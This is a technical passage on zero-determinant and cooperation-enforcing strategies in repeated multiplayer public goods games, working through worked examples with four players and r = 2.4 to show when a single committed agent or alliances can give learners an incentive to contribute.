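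Larger alliances can also fix payoffs that a single player can't. Two allies in the group of four can hold the outsiders' average at any value from 0.3 to 1.1. Three copies of the generous agent, which has a slope of 2/3, have a joint slope of zero, so they fix the fourth player's payoff at 1.4. If that player always defects, each copy contributes in 7/9 of the rounds, the pot receives 2⅓ contributions on average, and the defector's share is 1.4. If that player always contributes, so do the copies, and it again earns 1.4. Adding more generous agents can therefore remove any reason the remaining learner had to contribute.

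Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances in groups of seven with r = 3, where the outsiders used random memory-one strategies. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over the outsiders, and fair ones produced the least inequality. But once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the most by being generous, because fair and extortionate allies also hurt each other when they retaliated. The outsiders did not learn, so the results are little evidence of how the alliances would shape behaviour.

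Pan and colleagues seem to contradict this in their 2014 paper, where they state that several zero-determinant players cannot control the others by colluding, and that each "fights his own battle". But the two groups of researchers mean different things by acting together. Hilbe and colleagues let each ally enforce its own relation and then add the relations up. Pan and colleagues consider a column of the determinant that two players control jointly. Its entries contain products of the two players' probabilities, because the players randomise independently. To enforce a relation through this column, these products would have to match a linear combination of payoffs in every outcome, and in general they can't.

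Both results are correct, but the 2014 paper's broader conclusion is wrong, because players who act separately can still narrow the outcomes open to the outsiders. The 2015 version drops the claim from its main text. In that text, Pan and colleagues cite the work on alliances and propose "collusive ZD strategies", in which the players set a joint column although neither needs a zero-determinant strategy of its own.

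Two allies in the group of four can coordinate more closely by sharing a random number, so that they always contribute or defect together. They can then be treated as one player with two actions, and can fix the outsiders' average payoff anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2. This range is slightly wider than two separate strategies allow.

The power of large alliances also depends on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone receives a benefit b if at least one player volunteers at a cost c. Hilbe and colleagues find that no alliance, however large, can enforce an extortion factor above b/(b − c) in this game.

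### Games that may stop after any round

All these limits apply to a game that never ends. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, study group games where another round follows with probability δ, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

The smallest slope for extortionate and generous strategies stays where it was, but the first move becomes part of the strategy. A generous agent has to start by contributing and an extortionate one by defecting. The game must also be likely enough to continue. For both kinds of strategy in the public goods game, δ must be at least

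(1 − (1 − s)(r − r/n))/(1 − (1 − s)(1 − r/n)).

For the generous agent with s = 2/3, this gives a required δ of 6/13, or an average of 1.86 rounds. Slopes closer to 1 require longer games, averaging 14 rounds for a slope of 0.95 and 71 for 0.99. A larger group does not need a longer game. With twenty players and the same r and s, the required δ drops from 0.46 to 0.34, because s is then closer to the smallest enforceable slope and the strategy responds less to the others.

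Dimou and McAvoy's results for two-player games help explain this threshold. The opponent in these games may have any finite number of actions, so one can treat the three co-players as a single opponent with eight joint actions. In games such as this one, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to the payoffs, the smallest δ is how far the opponent can shift the relation in one round divided by how far the agent can shift it. For s = 2/3, the co-players can shift it by 0.4 and the agent by 0.867, which again gives 0.46. Dimou and McAvoy also prove that in such games the agent can ignore its own last action and respond only to the opponent's.

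Proportional tit-for-tat still enforces a linear payoff relation when the game may stop. Govaert and Cao prove that exact fairness is then impossible in groups too, but their conclusion that proportional tit-for-tat is no longer a zero-determinant strategy goes too far. The agent's first move accounts for a share 1 − δ of its total weight, and in all later rounds the agent copies its co-players' contribution rate. The two rates are therefore still linearly related, and so are the payoffs, though along a different line. With δ = 0.9 in the group of four, the slope is 0.93 instead of 1. The baseline is 1.4 if the agent starts by contributing and 0 if it starts by defecting, so the first move alone determines whether proportional tit-for-tat is slightly generous or slightly extortionate.

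Govaert and Cao also let the agent give its co-players unequal weights in the average, provided that it can see who contributed. Putting all the weight on one co-player, for example to deal with a single defector, achieves little in the public goods game. In an endless game, the agent can equalise its payoff with that player's by copying their last action, but no baseline satisfies the conditions for any slope below 1. The other two players also affect the pot, and the agent can't compensate for them while it responds to only one player.

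### Mistakes in seeing what others did

In 2014, Pan and colleagues left open whether zero-determinant strategies still work when players see each other's actions imperfectly. According to Govaert and Cao, other researchers have since extended the theory to include observation errors. For the public goods game, part of the answer already follows from the equal steps in the agent's probabilities.

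Suppose the generous agent misreads each co-player's action with probability 5%. If J co-players contribute on average, the agent sees an average of 0.9J + 0.15 contributors. Its contribution rate is still a linear function of J, so the payoffs are still linearly related, but the slope falls from 0.67 to 0.64 and the baseline from 1.4 to 1.34.

The difference matters most near full cooperation. If all three co-players always contribute, the agent sometimes mistakes a contribution for a defection, so it contributes in only 97.7% of the rounds. It earns 1.41 while they earn 1.39, so it is no longer strictly generous. The agent can't correct this by contributing more often after it sees three contributors, because it already contributes with probability 1 in that case if it contributed in the previous round itself. Relations with a baseline strictly between 0 and 1.4 leave some room for this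 correction.

### Partial contributions, other constraints and hidden costs

Many real contributions are partial. Ueda and Fujita let players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as contributing any share of a unit, and assume that everyone can see the share. They prove that this enlarges the set of enforceable relations in some games. The set stays the same in the public goods game, because full contribution and full defection already shift the relation as far as the agent can. An agent that gives only everything or nothing can enforce the same relations even if its co-players give partial amounts.

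Ueda and Fujita also describe strategies that repeat one intermediate action forever. In the group of four, an agent that always gives half a unit enforces a slope of 4/9 and a baseline of 0.7. Changing the fixed amount moves the baseline but not the slope, so the agent has to respond to the others to enforce a different slope.

Dimou and McAvoy describe strategies that can fix the expected value of any suitable function of the actions, even one that isn't a weighted sum of the payoffs. For the prisoner's dilemma, they show that such a constraint can confine the two players' payoffs to an area instead of a line. They also give an efficient linear-programming method for checking whether a player can enforce a given constraint. A developer could apply this method to a group by again treating the co-players as one opponent, although the number of joint actions doubles with each additional co-player.

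Enforcing a relation between payoffs also assumes that the agent knows the others' payoffs. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, drop this assumption for two players. Each player privately favours cooperation or defection and incurs an internal loss when it acts against that preference. Its opponent can't see the preference, so it can't tell when the loss occurs. Liu and colleagues prove that zero-determinant strategies don't exist in this setting. If the loss from cooperating against one's preference differs enough from the loss from defecting against it, a player can instead enforce an inequality, such as keeping the opponent's payoff below a chosen value. Liu and colleagues consider this better control than a zero-determinant strategy offers, though an inequality rules out fewer outcomes than an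 equation.

Their proof does not cover groups, but the basic problem carries over. Suppose each learner in the group of four bears a hidden cost of up to 0.1 per round. The agent can still enforce its relation exactly for payoffs from the pot, because these depend only on actions it can see. But the learners' true average payoff lies somewhere between the line and 0.1 below it.

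## Does an enforced relation give each learner a reason to contribute?

A zero-determinant strategy ties the agent's payoff to its co-players' average payoff. With two players, that average is the opponent's payoff, and Dimou and McAvoy point out that a player can use the relation to shape the opponent's incentives. The agent has less control in a larger group, where Pan and colleagues describe the controlled quantity as the co-players' total payoff. A learner can raise its own payoff while reducing that total.

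If the slope s is positive, the learners as a group do best by always contributing. The agent's payoff and the learners' average payoff then rise and fall together, so both are highest when the total payoff of the whole group is highest. Each contribution adds r − 1 to that total, and the total rises whenever the learners contribute more, even after allowing for the agent's reaction. Hilbe and colleagues likewise conclude that players facing extortion do best collectively by cooperating in every round.

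None of this shows that a single learner should contribute. A learner pays the full cost of its contribution but shares the return with three others, so whether it should contribute depends on how strongly the agent reacts to that learner alone.

### How strongly the agent reacts to one learner

We compare a learner that always contributes with one that never does, with the other two learners' behavior unchanged. Hilbe and colleagues' conditions for stable cooperation concern groups in which everyone uses a zero-determinant strategy, so we derive the consequences for a single agent here from the definitions.

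In the long run, the agent's contribution rate is q = (p₀ + dJ)/(1 − m), where J is the average number of co-players who contribute. If one learner always contributes instead of never, J rises by 1 and q rises by

κ = d/(1 − m).

This long-run response is larger than d, the agent's reaction in the next round, because the agent's own last action also affects what it does next. For the generous agent with s = 2/3 and φ = 1/2, one more contributor raises the agent's probability of contributing by 0.067 in the next round. Since m is 0.567, the probability is then 0.038 higher in the round after that, 0.021 higher in the following round, and so on. These increases sum to 2/13, or 0.154.

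In terms of the slope, the response is

κ = [1/(n − 1) − (1 − s)r/n] / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − r/n)].

The reaction strength φ cancels out of κ, so the generous agent cannot increase κ by switching to the faster 13-sided die. The baseline l doesn't appear in κ either, so a generous agent and an extortionate agent with the same slope give each learner the same incentive, although the learner's payoffs differ.

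κ is at most 1/(n − 1), because the agent's contribution rate rises by (n − 1)κ as J goes from 0 to n − 1, and it can't rise by more than 1. To reach this limit, the agent must never contribute in the long run if nobody else does, and always contribute if everyone else does. Its contribution rate then always equals the average rate of its co-players, which makes the strategy fair.

The derivation holds even if the long-run averages don't converge. By Akin's lemma, the expected averages over the first M rounds satisfy the equation for q with an error of at most 1/((1 − m)M), which is about 2.3/M for the generous agent.

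### When contributing pays for one learner

A learner receives r/n for every unit in the pot. By always contributing, it adds one unit of its own per round and κ units from the agent, at a cost of 1. Its payoff therefore changes by

(r/n)(1 + κ) − 1.

With the largest possible κ, this becomes r/(n − 1) − 1. **One zero-determinant agent can therefore give an individual learner a reason to contribute only if r is greater than n − 1.** The game is a dilemma only when r is less than n, so r must lie between n − 1 and n.

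In the group of four, r would have to be above 3 for a learner to gain by contributing. At r = 2.4, a learner loses 0.2 per round by contributing if the agent is fair, and 0.31 if the agent is generous with s = 2/3.

These losses are the same whatever the other two learners do, as long as they don't react. If they never contribute and the agent is generous, the third learner earns 0.32 by never contributing either, because the agent still contributes in 54% of the rounds. The learner earns only 0.02 if it always contributes. Its payoff depends only on how often it contributes, so it can't make up for the loss on each contribution by timing its contributions or using memory.

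The fair agent's effect is limited because it contributes at the average rate of the three learners, so every three units from them bring one more from the agent. The pot therefore holds 4/3 as much as the learners put in, and each learner's share of it is r/3 times the learners' combined contributions. The learners are in effect playing a public goods game with three players instead of four and the same r, which is still a dilemma if r is below 3.

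With two players, removing one leaves no dilemma. The condition is then r > 1, which always holds, so tit-for-tat makes cooperation the best reply in every two-player public goods game. With n players, r can range from 1 to n, but only values above n − 1 meet the condition. These make up half of the range for three players, a third for four and a nineteenth for twenty. The usual laboratory range of r ends at 0.75n, which is exactly where the condition starts to hold for four players. For larger groups, only values of r above the laboratory range meet it.

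Generosity makes the condition stricter. For a slope below 1, substituting κ shows that contributing can pay at some r below n only if

s > (n − 2)/(n − 1).

For four players, the slope must be above 2/3. The generous agent in the running example has a slope of exactly 2/3, so it could not make contributing worthwhile in a four-player dilemma at any value of r. With s = 0.9, it could do so for r above about 3.18.

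The equal steps in the agent's probabilities cause the difficulty. The agent has to react equally to each co-player, so a lone defector triggers only a fraction of the response that three defectors would. A strategy without equal steps can react much more strongly to the first defection, and Li and Hao show that it can make full cooperation each co-player's best outcome if r is greater than n/2.

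### Learners that move as a bloc

Suppose that one owner controls all three learners and trains them to maximise their joint payoff. They now switch together from never contributing to always contributing. Each member's payoff changes by

(r(n − 1)/n)(1 + κ) − 1.

Substituting κ turns this into s(r − 1)/[s + (1 − s)r/n], which is positive exactly when s is positive. The enforced relation therefore gives the learners a collective reason to contribute. The table shows the change per round for each learner that switches, holding the remaining learners' behaviour fixed.

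| Agent | κ | One learner switches | Two switch together | All three switch together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never or always contributes | 0 | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| Generous, s = 2/3 | 0.15 | −0.31 | +0.38 | +1.08 |
| Fair | 0.33 | −0.20 | +0.60 | +1.40 |

The top row shows that a bloc would contribute even if the agent never did. Three learners facing a defecting agent earn nothing if they all defect and 0.8 each if they all contribute. In general, a bloc of all the learners gains by contributing alongside an unconditional defector whenever r is greater than n/(n − 1), which is 1.33 for four players. Above this value, a bloc's cooperation is little evidence that the agent's strategy caused it. This applies to Li and Hao's simulated alliance of two learners in a three-player game with r = 2.

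When r is below n/(n − 1), the agent's response determines whether the bloc gains by contributing. With r = 1.2 in the group of four, each member of the bloc loses 0.1 by contributing if the agent always defects, but gains 0.2 if the agent is fair. In a two-player game, n/(n − 1) is 2, so every dilemma falls in this lower range. The single opponent is both an individual learner and the whole bloc, so two-player results can't separate the individual's incentive from the bloc's.

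With four players and r = 1.5, an equaliser fixes the learners' average payoff, so they gain nothing as a bloc by contributing. Its κ is −1/9, so a learner that contributes alone loses 0.67 per round, slightly more than the 0.625 it would lose if the agent didn't react.

Li and Hao make a related calculation for colluding players, which is the case κ = 0. If a bloc defects while everyone else keeps contributing, its members gain only if r is less than n divided by the size of the bloc. For two players out of four, the limit is 2, so at r = 2.4 a pair that defects together loses 0.2 each, the reverse of the gain in the table.

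A bloc needs something to hold it together, such as a common owner or a binding agreement. If each learner can leave on its own and the others carry on as before, the first column applies again and a learner does better by leaving.

### Learners that reciprocate among themselves

So far, we have assumed that the other learners don't react when one learner changes its contribution. If they do, a contribution returns more than κ. Contributing benefits the learner if the combined long-run response of everyone else is greater than n/r − 1, which is 0.67 in the example. A fair agent provides half of this, and the other learners have to provide the rest.

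Suppose some of the other learners use proportional tit-for-tat and any others keep their contribution rates fixed. The third learner's gain or loss from always contributing is then as follows.

| Other learners who reciprocate | Agent never reacts | Generous agent, s = 2/3 | Fair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| One | −0.20 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| Two | +0.20 | +0.64 | +1.40 |

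When exactly one other learner reciprocates, the fair agent turns a learner's loss of 0.2 from contributing into a gain of 0.2. When both other learners reciprocate, the third has a reason to contribute even if the agent never reacts, but a fair agent makes that reason much stronger.

This may explain why a single fixed player could influence small groups in the simulations that Hilbe and colleagues published in 2015. They set r to 2, which is too low for one agent's response alone to give each learner a reason to contribute in groups of three or more, but the adapting players could also adopt reciprocal strategies.

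The learners can also gradually stop reciprocating. Suppose the agent is fair, all three learners use proportional tit-for-tat, and everyone is contributing. A learner that switches to contributing unconditionally still earns 1.4, so it loses nothing by switching. A second learner can do the same. The last reciprocating learner now faces two learners that no longer react, and it gains 0.2 by defecting. Once it defects, the agent is the only player still reacting, and each of the other two learners would also gain by defecting. Hilbe and colleagues describe the same process in evolving populations of generous players, where unconditional cooperators spread because they do equally well, and defectors can then return.

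### When everyone uses the same generous strategy

In their paper on alliances, Hilbe and colleagues prove that a generous strategy can be a Nash equilibrium. If every player in the group uses it, nobody gains by switching to another strategy, provided that

s ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1).

The proof treats all players but one as an alliance. The alliance's joint slope is (n − 1)s − (n − 2), and its line passes through the full-cooperation payoff. If the joint slope is positive, the remaining player could earn more than that payoff only if the alliance's members did too, on average. The whole group would then earn more than full cooperation yields, which is impossible. If the joint slope is zero, the remaining player earns the full-cooperation payoff whatever it does. If the joint slope is negative, the remaining player earns more when the alliance earns less, so it has an incentive to defect.

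The limit is 2/3 for four players and about 0.95 for twenty. In larger groups, strategies therefore have to be almost fair. Hilbe and colleagues (2015) express the same limit in terms of group size. A lone defector does better than a contributor in a generous group if n is greater than (2 − s)/(1 − s).

This result doesn't mean that one generous agent can sustain cooperation among learners, because in the proof all n − 1 other players react to the defector and to each other. Suppose three players in a four-player game use a generous strategy with s = 0.8, which is well above the limit for that group size, and the fourth always defects. Each of the three contributes less because of the defector, and less again because the other two have cut back, until they contribute in only 57% of the rounds. The defector earns 1.02, which is 0.38 less than the 1.4 it would earn by always contributing. If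 only one player uses the strategy and two others contribute unconditionally, that player still contributes in 77% of the rounds, and the defector earns 1.66, or 0.26 more than by contributing.

The equilibrium condition also doesn't depend on r, whereas a single agent needs r to be above n − 1. Both conditions require the slope s to be above (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is enough for a group of generous players but not for a single agent.

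The same limit determines what happens when a population of zero-determinant players adapts in small steps. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2021) finds that the slope stays constant while the baseline changes. If the slope is above the limit, a player gains by raising its baseline slightly, and the population moves towards generosity. If the slope is below the limit, a player gains by lowering its baseline, and the population ends up extortionate. However, generosity may not spread even when it is stable against a single defector. In the paper's simulated groups of ten, with a slope just above the limit, unconditional defectors displaced generous players at every population size from 10 to 1,000.

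A developer could get closer to the equilibrium case by adding more committed agents. Each fair agent makes the learners' game smaller by one player, so with k fair agents in a group of n, a learner gains r/(n − k) − 1 by contributing. This gain is positive if r is greater than the number of learners. At r = 2.4, a group of four needs two fair agents, but a group of twenty needs eighteen.

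## Can a strategy that is not zero-determinant do better?

A strategy that is not zero-determinant can do better, up to a point. In the group of four, a zero-determinant agent can give a single learner a reason to contribute only if r is above 3. An agent that reacts more sharply to the first defection needs only an r above 2, so r = 2.4 is enough. No strategy works if r is below 2, and sharp reactions also have drawbacks.

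### The most that one agent can take away

The agent's only means of influence is its own contribution. A learner that defects while everyone else contributes saves 1 − r/n per round. If the agent then stops contributing, the learner loses r/n per round. The loss is larger than the saving only if

r > n/2.

In the example, a lone defector earns 1.8 while the agent still contributes and 1.2 after the agent stops contributing, compared with 1.4 under full cooperation. For defection to earn less than cooperation on average, the agent therefore has to withhold its contribution in more than two thirds of the rounds.

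With a fifth player and the same r, a lone defector earns 1.44 even if the agent never contributes again. Li and Hao prove the limit for memory-one strategies, but it holds for any memory length because the calculation already covers complete withdrawal by the agent. If k agents withdraw together, however, r has to exceed only n/(k + 1), so a group of twenty at r = 2.4 needs eight such agents, compared with eighteen fair ones.

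A lone agent can lower the threshold for r to n/2 by concentrating its response. Its contribution rate can rise by at most 1 in total as the number of contributing learners goes from zero to three. A learner gains by contributing only if that raises the agent's rate by more than n/r − 1, which is 2/3 in the example. A fair agent spreads the rise evenly, so each learner raises the rate by only 1/3. An agent can instead contribute only if all three learners contributed in the last round. This is the strictest of the old threshold versions of tit-for-tat, called strict tit-for-tat here. With this rule, the agent's rate rises only when the third learner contributes, and it rises by the full 1.

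The table gives the change in a learner's payoff if it always contributes instead of never contributing, depending on how many of the other two learners always contribute. The last row is for an agent that plays win-stay lose-shift, which here starts by contributing and then contributes only if everyone took the same action in the previous round.

| Agent | Neither contributes | One contributes | Both contribute |
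|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Strict tit-for-tat | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | −0.70 | −0.40 | +0.20 |

Only the last learner to start contributing has a reason to do so. The first loses more than it would with a fair agent. It loses most with a win-stay lose-shift agent, because that agent contributes every other round when all three learners defect and stops as soon as one contributes. A sharp strategy can therefore protect full cooperation that already exists, but it gives a group of defectors no reason to start cooperating.

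No other strategy can fix this at r = 2.4. For contributing to be a learner's better choice whatever the other learners do, the agent's rate would have to rise by more than 2/3 three times in a row, but it can rise by only 1 in total. For a group of n players, the same calculation gives the earlier condition, r > n − 1, so it applies to every strategy a single agent could use.

### A cap on each learner's payoff

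Li and Hao, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2019 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, call a memory-one strategy cooperation-enforcing if it meets three conditions:

- The agent contributes in the first round.
- It contributes again after every round in which everyone contributed.
- Either all players earn the full-cooperation payoff, or every co-player earns strictly less than that.

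Under the third condition, a cooperation-enforcing strategy lets a learner reach the maximum of 1.4 only if everyone contributes. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) points out that, with two players, if a strategy only sets a maximum, the opponent may be able to reach it without cooperating fully. The three copies of the generous agent described earlier have this weakness, since they give the fourth player 1.4 even if it always defects. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies partners, a related class of two-player strategies that never defect first and can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium.

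Like the theory of zero-determinant strategies, Li and Hao's proof starts from Akin's lemma, but it uses the lemma differently. Write p(C, j) for the agent's probability of contributing after a round in which it and j co-players contributed, and p(D, j) for its probability of contributing after a round in which it defected and j co-players contributed. Let w = 1 − p(C, n − 2) be the probability that the agent withdraws after a round in which it contributed and exactly one co-player defected.

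When r is above n/2, a learner can earn more than the full-cooperation payoff only when it is the sole defector. In the example, the sole defector gets 0.4 more than the full-cooperation payoff of 1.4, and the agent's probability of contributing then falls by w. By Akin's lemma, the changes in this probability average out to zero, so it has to rise again in other rounds. It can rise only after a round in which the agent defected, and in such a round the learner earns less than 1.4. The agent has to make the learner lose more in these rounds, relative to 1.4, than it gained as the sole defector.

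It does so if the following holds after every possible round:

w × (learner's payoff − 1.4) ≤ −0.4 × (change in the agent's probability of contributing).

The right-hand side averages zero in the long run, so the learner's average payoff can't exceed 1.4. A zero-determinant strategy requires an equation that holds exactly in every outcome, which is possible only for the co-players' average payoff. This bound requires only an inequality, which holds for each co-player separately.

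Adding up the inequality over the rounds also limits the learner's total lead. The agent's probability can't fall by more than 1 overall, so a learner's expected total payoff never exceeds 1.4 per round by more than 0.4/w. If the agent always withdraws after a lone defection, this lead is at most the gain from one defection.

### The inequalities in the group of four

Li and Hao's first theorem turns this argument into limits on the agent's probabilities. For r > n/2, a strategy is cooperation-enforcing if it contributes in the first round, has p(C, n − 1) = 1 and w > 0, and satisfies

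- p(D, n − 1) < w(r/n)/(1 − r/n),
- p(D, j) < w(r − 1 − rj/n)/(1 − r/n) for every j from 0 to n − 2.

The remaining probabilities, which apply when the agent contributed and at least two co-players defected, can take any value. For four players and r = 2.4, the limits are as follows.

| Co-players who contributed (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent contributed | any | any | 1 − w | 1 |
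| After the agent defected, less than | 3.5w | 2w | 0.5w | 1.5w |

If the agent always withdraws after a single defection, w is 1 and three of the four limits are above 1, so any probability satisfies them. The remaining limit requires p(D, 2), the agent's probability of returning while one learner is still defecting, to be below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the agent would contribute in a third of the rounds against a persistent lone defector. The defector would then earn 1.2 + 0.6/3 = 1.4, the same as it would by contributing.

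The limit on p(D, 3) prevents a learner from profiting by defecting once and then going back to contributing. The learner gains 0.4 by defecting and loses 0.6 in each round that the agent doesn't contribute. The agent therefore has to withhold its contribution for more than two thirds of a round on average, which it does if w/p(D, 3) is above 2/3.

An agent can also use a smaller w, but all the limits then shrink in proportion. With w = 0.2, it overlooks four out of five lone defections, but p(D, 2) has to stay below 0.1, so the agent is slow to resume contributing after it stops. Proportional tit-for-tat is well over the limit. Its w is 1/3, so p(D, 2) would have to be below 1/6, but it is 2/3.

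Li and Hao illustrate the cap with three players and r = 2, where each player earns 1 if everyone cooperates. They matched a win-stay lose-shift player with randomly drawn memory-one co-players 100,000 times, and no co-player earned more than 1.

They also state that if everyone uses a cooperation-enforcing strategy, the result is a Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by deviating after any outcome, including outcomes that the strategies would never produce. The proof supports only the weaker claim that nobody gains by deviating from full cooperation. For example, suppose each of four players contributes only after full cooperation or after a round in which that player defected and exactly one co-player contributed. This strategy meets all the conditions at r = 2.4. If all four players defect in the same round, they keep defecting and earn 0. But if one of them broke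 the rule by contributing in the next two rounds, the group would return to full cooperation and each player would earn 1.4 per round.

### Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift

Two well-known strategies from the prisoner's dilemma have group versions that satisfy the theorem. The group version of grim trigger contributes after full cooperation and defects after anything else, so p(C, n − 1) is 1 and all other entries are 0. It is cooperation-enforcing whenever r is above n/2.

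Win-stay lose-shift has one more entry equal to 1, p(D, 0). The limit on this entry is above 1 if r > 2n/(n + 1), so Li and Hao require r to be above both n/2 and 2n/(n + 1). With three or more players, n/2 is at least as large as 2n/(n + 1), so the second condition matters only for two players, where r has to be above 4/3.

The printed corollary sets p(D, n − 1) to 1 instead of p(D, 0), which appears to be a misprint. The condition r > 2n/(n + 1) is the one the theorem requires for p(D, 0) = 1, and Hilbe and colleagues define the group strategy that way in their 2015 paper. The strategy as printed is strict tit-for-tat, for which r > n/2 would be enough.

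Li and Hao also remark that cooperation-enforcing strategies come to resemble grim trigger as r falls towards n/2. In groups of three or more, this is true of only one entry in the strategy, the agent's probability of returning to cooperation while one learner still defects, which has to go to zero. Win-stay lose-shift, unlike grim trigger, returns to cooperation after everyone defects, and it still enforces cooperation as r approaches n/2.

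The condition is much weaker if everyone uses win-stay lose-shift, which Hilbe and colleagues report is a Nash equilibrium if r is at least 2n/(n + 1). This threshold is below 2 for any group size, because all the other players withdraw together in response to a lone defector. In a group of twenty, that means nineteen players withdraw, whereas a single agent acting alone would need an r above 10. However, in their evolutionary simulations at r = 2.4, the strategy became less common as groups grew. The population spent over 20% of the time close to win-stay lose-shift in groups of fewer than five, and 12% in groups of seven.

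### How much of the collusion resistance comes from the strategy?

Li and Hao prove in their second theorem that any cooperation-enforcing strategy is also collusion-resistant, meaning that no group of co-players can raise its average payoff above the full-cooperation level by deviating together. The proof is the calculation described earlier: if everyone else, including the agent, keeps contributing, m colluders gain only if r is below n/m. Since r is above n/2, two or more colluders cannot gain.

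This calculation does not depend on the agent's strategy, so an agent that always contributes would pass the same test. Two colluding learners in the example would also not gain if only one of them defected, because they would earn 1.8 and 0.8, an average of 1.3 instead of 1.4. At r = 1.8, a colluding pair would gain by both defecting, since each would earn 0.9 instead of the 0.8 earned under full cooperation, but no cooperation-enforcing strategy exists at that value of r.

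A better proof starts from the strategy's definition. No co-player can earn more than the full-cooperation payoff, whatever the others do, so the average of a group of co-players can't exceed it either. This proof covers colluders who exploit the way the agent reacts. It also shows that one colluder can't get more than 1.4 at its partners' expense, as it could if the agent contributed unconditionally. At this r, though, the agent's reaction is needed to deter a learner acting alone, not to limit the colluders' average.

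### Bystanders and mistakes

When the agent withdraws because of one defector, it lowers the defector's payoff from 1.8 to 1.2. The two learners that still contribute drop from 0.8 to 0.2, while the agent's own payoff rises from 0.8 to 1.2. Each of the two could now gain 0.4 per round by defecting as well. If they do, the first defector no longer has any reason to resume contributing. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) note in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* that it is hard in a group to identify whom to reciprocate towards.

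Players respond to mistakes as they do to deliberate defections. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives the long-run cooperation rates for two players who use the same strategy and rarely make mistakes: zero with grim trigger, one half with tit-for-tat, and practically one with win-stay lose-shift. Pinheiro and colleagues describe how win-stay lose-shift, which they call all-or-none, recovers from mistakes in groups. After one player's mistake, everyone defects for a round, and because that round was unanimous, everyone contributes again in the next.

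Li and Hao therefore recommend win-stay lose-shift over grim trigger when there is noise. But win-stay lose-shift restores cooperation only if the other players join in the round of defection. Suppose the three learners always try to contribute, and all four players make mistakes at the same low rate. After any mistake, a win-stay lose-shift agent sees a mixed round and defects. The learners keep contributing, so every later round is also mixed, and the agent keeps defecting until it contributes by mistake. A mistake by any of the four players ends cooperation, but only a mistake by the agent restores it, so the agent withholds its contribution in four fifths of the rounds. Grim trigger plays the same way here, and under either strategy the agent's average payoff is 1.72 and each learner's is 0.92.

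Strict tit-for-tat avoids this because the agent contributes again as soon as all three learners do. If a learner makes a mistake, the agent withholds its contribution for one round. But if all four players use strict tit-for-tat, a single mistake leads to universal defection, which lasts until further mistakes happen to restore cooperation.

The inequalities allow a strategy that handles both situations. In the group of four at r = 2.4, the agent can set p(C, 3), p(D, 3) and p(D, 0) to 1 and every other probability to 0. Among steady contributors, this strategy behaves like strict tit-for-tat. In a group of four copies, full cooperation returns three rounds after a single mistake. Like win-stay lose-shift, however, it contributes every second round when all the learners defect, and so loses 0.2 per round on average.

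Misreading the others' actions is harder to deal with. If strict tit-for-tat misreads each learner's action with probability 5%, it correctly sees all three learners contribute in only 86% of the rounds in which they do. The generous zero-determinant agent would still contribute in 97.7% of those rounds. Under strict tit-for-tat, a learner's gain from contributing alongside the other two falls from 0.20 to 0.09, and it disappears above an error rate of about 9%.

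Tolerance can become an advantage when mistakes are common. Pinheiro and colleagues simulated evolving populations whose members react only to the number of contributors in the last round. All-or-none behaviour prevailed in groups of two to ten, with r at 0.85n and players doing the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time. In groups of five with error rates above 10%, the successful strategies also contributed after nearly unanimous rounds.

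### Longer memory and friendly rivals

A longer memory can sustain cooperation at a low r if everyone uses it. *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) extends win-stay lose-shift to strategies that contribute only if each of the last k rounds was unanimous. It is an equilibrium for everyone to play this way if k is at least (1 − r/n)/(r − 1). With four players, one round is enough at r = 2.4, and four rounds are enough at r = 1.2. But a longer memory does not help a single agent deter a defector. At r = 1.2, for example, a lone defector earns 0.6 even after the agent has stopped contributing for good, compared with 0.2 under full cooperation.

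In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek use longer memory for a different purpose. They look for a strategy that achieves full cooperation with copies of itself when mistakes are rare, and that never lets a co-player earn more than its user in the long run. They call such a strategy a friendly rival. Proportional tit-for-tat doesn't qualify in groups, because a lone defector earns more than the agent using it.

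Their strategy, CAPRI-n, extends the two-player strategy from *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020). It keeps count of how often each player has defected since the last round of full cooperation:

- Cooperate if everyone contributed in the last round.
- Accept punishment by contributing if no co-player has defected more often than you have.
- Punish by defecting if some co-player has defected more often.
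- Recover by contributing if, after a long stretch of universal defection, all players but one have just contributed.
- In all other cases, defect.

The first three rules apply only while the players' defection counts over the remembered rounds differ by less than n. The strategy remembers the last 2n − 1 rounds, or seven in a group of four. Any friendly rival has to remember at least n rounds, because with a shorter memory it can't tell a player who is correcting someone else's mistake from one who is attacking.

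The proof that a group of friendly rivals is in equilibrium assumes that all but one player use the strategy. The remaining player can't earn more than the others, and the group can't earn more in total than it would under full cooperation, so that player can't earn more than the full-cooperation payoff. The proof holds for any r between 1 and n.

The limit of n/2 applies again to a single friendly rival among learners. Each learner earns no more than the agent, and so no more than the average of their two payoffs. Each unit that either of them contributes brings the pair 2r/n. If r is above n/2, this is more than the unit cost, so the pair's average is highest when everyone contributes. At r = 2.4, a friendly rival therefore also caps each learner's payoff at 1.4. Unlike the cooperation-enforcing strategies, it guarantees that no learner earns more than the agent.

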